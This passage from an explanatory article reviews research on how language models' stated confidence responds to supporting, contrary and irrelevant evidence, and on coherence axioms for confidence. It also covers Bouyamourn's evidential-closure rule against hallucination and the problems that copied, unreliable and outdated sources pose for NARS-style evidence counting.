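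| Evidence in the prompt | GPT-3.5, confidence | GPT-3.5, accuracy | GPT-4o, confidence | GPT-4o, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 67.0 | 92.5 | 73.0 |
| Supporting | 94.3 | 84.1 | 98.6 | 91.5 |
| About half of the supporting sentences | 92.8 | 77.0 | 94.8 | 82.0 |
| Supporting, plus half as many contrary sentences | 94.5 | 84.7 | 97.7 | 90.5 |
| Contrary only | 82.7 | 57.2 | 87.5 | 67.5 |
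| Irrelevant | 71.4 | 53.0 | 86.1 | 70.0 |

Both models became more confident when they received good evidence and less confident when they received only part of it, as they should. Irrelevant evidence lowered both confidence and accuracy, though it should have had no effect. Text from a completely different field was less distracting than text from the same field.

Contrary evidence produced less consistent results. On SciQ, both models lowered their confidence when all the evidence was contrary. On grade-school mathematics, however, GPT-3.5's confidence rose from 74.0% to 93.1% with contrary evidence, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. When the prompt mixed supporting and contrary sentences, confidence stayed about as high as with supporting sentences alone. In another test, confidence held steady even with equal numbers of supporting and contrary sentences, for which simple counting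 would give a frequency of 0.5.

Kim and colleagues treat this as a departure from Bayesian principles, but it may be a sensible response. Accuracy also stayed high, so the models had evidently recognized most of the contrary sentences as false, and a reader who knows a sentence is false shouldn't count it as evidence. This ability wouldn't help with an obscure birthday, because the model has no knowledge of its own against which to check the sentences.

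The researchers also compared stronger and weaker versions of correct evidence, such as a reputable source and an anonymous post, or a controlled experiment and a witness's observation. The models stated higher confidence when given the stronger version. But accuracy was sometimes higher with the less credible source or the less detailed text, so the extra confidence wasn't always justified. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers didn't rise with the strength of the evidence. These are old models, and newer ones may do better.

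Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, ask whether a model's confidence behaves like a probability at all. One of their axioms is that the probabilities of the different possible answers to a question add up to 1. Another is that a model shouldn't be more confident in its answer to a two-part question than in its answer to the second part when it has been told the first. For example, it shouldn't be more confident about the capital of the country where someone was born than about the capital when it has been told the country, because answering the whole question correctly requires getting the capital right.

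Matta and colleagues tested Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 30 billion weights, and measured its confidence in several ways. When the model stated its confidence in words, the sum of its confidences in the different answers to one question differed from 1 by about 5 on average, so the combined confidence was often several hundred percent. When they measured confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed, the sum was always 1 because of how this measure is defined. But on 31% of the two-part questions, this measure showed more confidence about the whole question than about its easier second part.

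Some of those violations must be due to chance, because shares of 16 answers vary between sets of samples. The measure also assumes that a model that varies its answers is unsure, which isn't always true. Stated confidence broke the same rule only 4.9% of the time, but mainly because it was near 100% for almost everything. Matta and colleagues also report that RLHF and step-by-step reasoning made confidence more useful without making it coherent. NARS would fail the first axiom too if someone treated its expectations for 365 dates as the probabilities of rival answers, so an explicit count of evidence doesn't guarantee coherent probabilities.

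Neither experiment varied the number of independent reports while holding their share constant, as the ferry example does. The experiments show that models often respond poorly to the quality and relevance of evidence, but not how well a model distinguishes 3 of 4 from 75 of 100 when both counts are in its prompt.

### Saying only what the evidence supports

A store of evidence reduces factual errors only if it affects what the model writes. *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure* (Bouyamourn, 2023) proposes a strict rule called evidential closure, which requires every statement in a model's output to either appear in the model's evidence or mean the same as a statement that does. Bouyamourn calls a model that meets this rule faithful, and calls it factual if its evidence is also correct.

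He argues that ordinary language models have no such constraint, because pretraining doesn't label sentences as true or false. If two worlds had the same training text but different election winners, the trained model would be the same in both. It would therefore give the same answer about who won, which would be false in at least one of them. Restricting the text to true sentences doesn't solve this, because a model can combine parts of true sentences into a false one.

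These theorems show that errors are possible but not how common they are. Bouyamourn says explicitly that models don't always hallucinate. The election argument would also apply to a historian who had read only that text. In practice, the winner of an election usually affects what people write, so a model can be right about most elections without observing the truth directly. The singleton bound is more useful here because it identifies the facts on which the text is a poor guide.

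In Bouyamourn's remedy, Learn-Babble-Prune, the system first collects verified statements and learns to recognize paraphrases of them. A language model then generates a candidate answer. A program prints the answer if it matches or paraphrases a verified statement, and otherwise prints "I don't know". Bouyamourn offers this as a conceptual framework and reports no experiment. He expects that reinforcement learning could achieve something similar more efficiently, with a tolerable loss of accuracy.

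The rule is stricter than most users would want. If the evidence contains Einstein's birthplace and that town's country, but no statement that combines them, the system must not say which country he was born in. The rule could be loosened to allow valid inferences as well as paraphrases, but someone would have to decide which inferences are safe. Bouyamourn also concedes that the evidence may cover far less than a model's weights do, and that people in some fields disagree about what counts as evidence.

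A scraped encyclopedia could serve as the evidence set in place of a full belief store, since the rule depends only on whether a statement has support, not how much. Counting reports would allow a graded rule, such as printing a statement only if its expectation is at least 90%. With k = 1, that requires four supporting reports and none against. A birthday that appears in a single obituary has an expectation of 75%, so the system would withhold it even though birthdays in obituaries are usually right. The facts that language models most often get wrong also have the fewest sources, and a rule based on the number of reports would suppress many of the true ones.

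### Copies, weak sources and old reports

Counting reports is only informative if the reports are separate. If 100 websites copy a wrong date from one obituary, a system that counts each website will have a confidence of 0.99 in the error, when the evidence justifies 0.50. To avoid double counting, NARS gives each input an identifying number and attaches it to every conclusion drawn from that input. If two beliefs share a number, Wang's rule is to keep the one with the higher confidence instead of combining their evidence. This rule is cautious, because it can discard separate reports along with the shared ones. If one belief rests on ten reports and another on eight, with one in common, NARS uses the ten and ignores the other seven.

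The identifying numbers can't be used to detect copying that happened before the reports reached the system. The 100 websites are entered as 100 inputs with different numbers, and nothing in the logic shows that they share an origin. Someone has to find that out by comparing wording and dates or by following citations. Bayesian methods also need this information.

Sources also differ in reliability. On a yes-or-no question with no initial reason to favour either answer, eight sources that are each independently right 60% of the time must agree to justify as much trust as one register that is right 95% of the time. NARS can give the register more weight, since an amount of evidence needn't be a whole number, but something has to determine that weight. A system could learn it from each source's record on questions with known answers, though sources on an obscure subject may have no such record.

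Old reports cause the opposite difficulty, because they may be reliable and independent but out of date. Suppose 100 earlier notices put a swimming pool's opening time at seven and a new one puts it at eight. Revision, which combines old and new evidence, leaves "the pool opens at seven" with a frequency of 0.99. Wang distinguishes this from updating, which discards the old evidence and is what the system should do here. NARS has rules for statements about time, which may help, but a program must first recognize that the new notice reports a change and doesn't merely conflict with the old ones.

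Translation also adds errors. If a language model misreads an idiom in the same way in 50 documents, the store receives 50 pieces of evidence for a claim that appears in none of them. The step that matches terms can mistake two people with similar names for one person and combine the evidence about them. If it treats "the mayor of Lisbon" and "Lisbon's mayor" as different terms, it splits the evidence for one belief between two entries, and both look weaker than they should.

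How much these problems matter in practice is unknown because neither project that joins a language model to NARS has reported a large test on real facts. A direct test would pair the same language model with each of two stores containing identical statements, one with evidence counts and one without, and compare how many false answers the two systems give when both answer the same number of questions.
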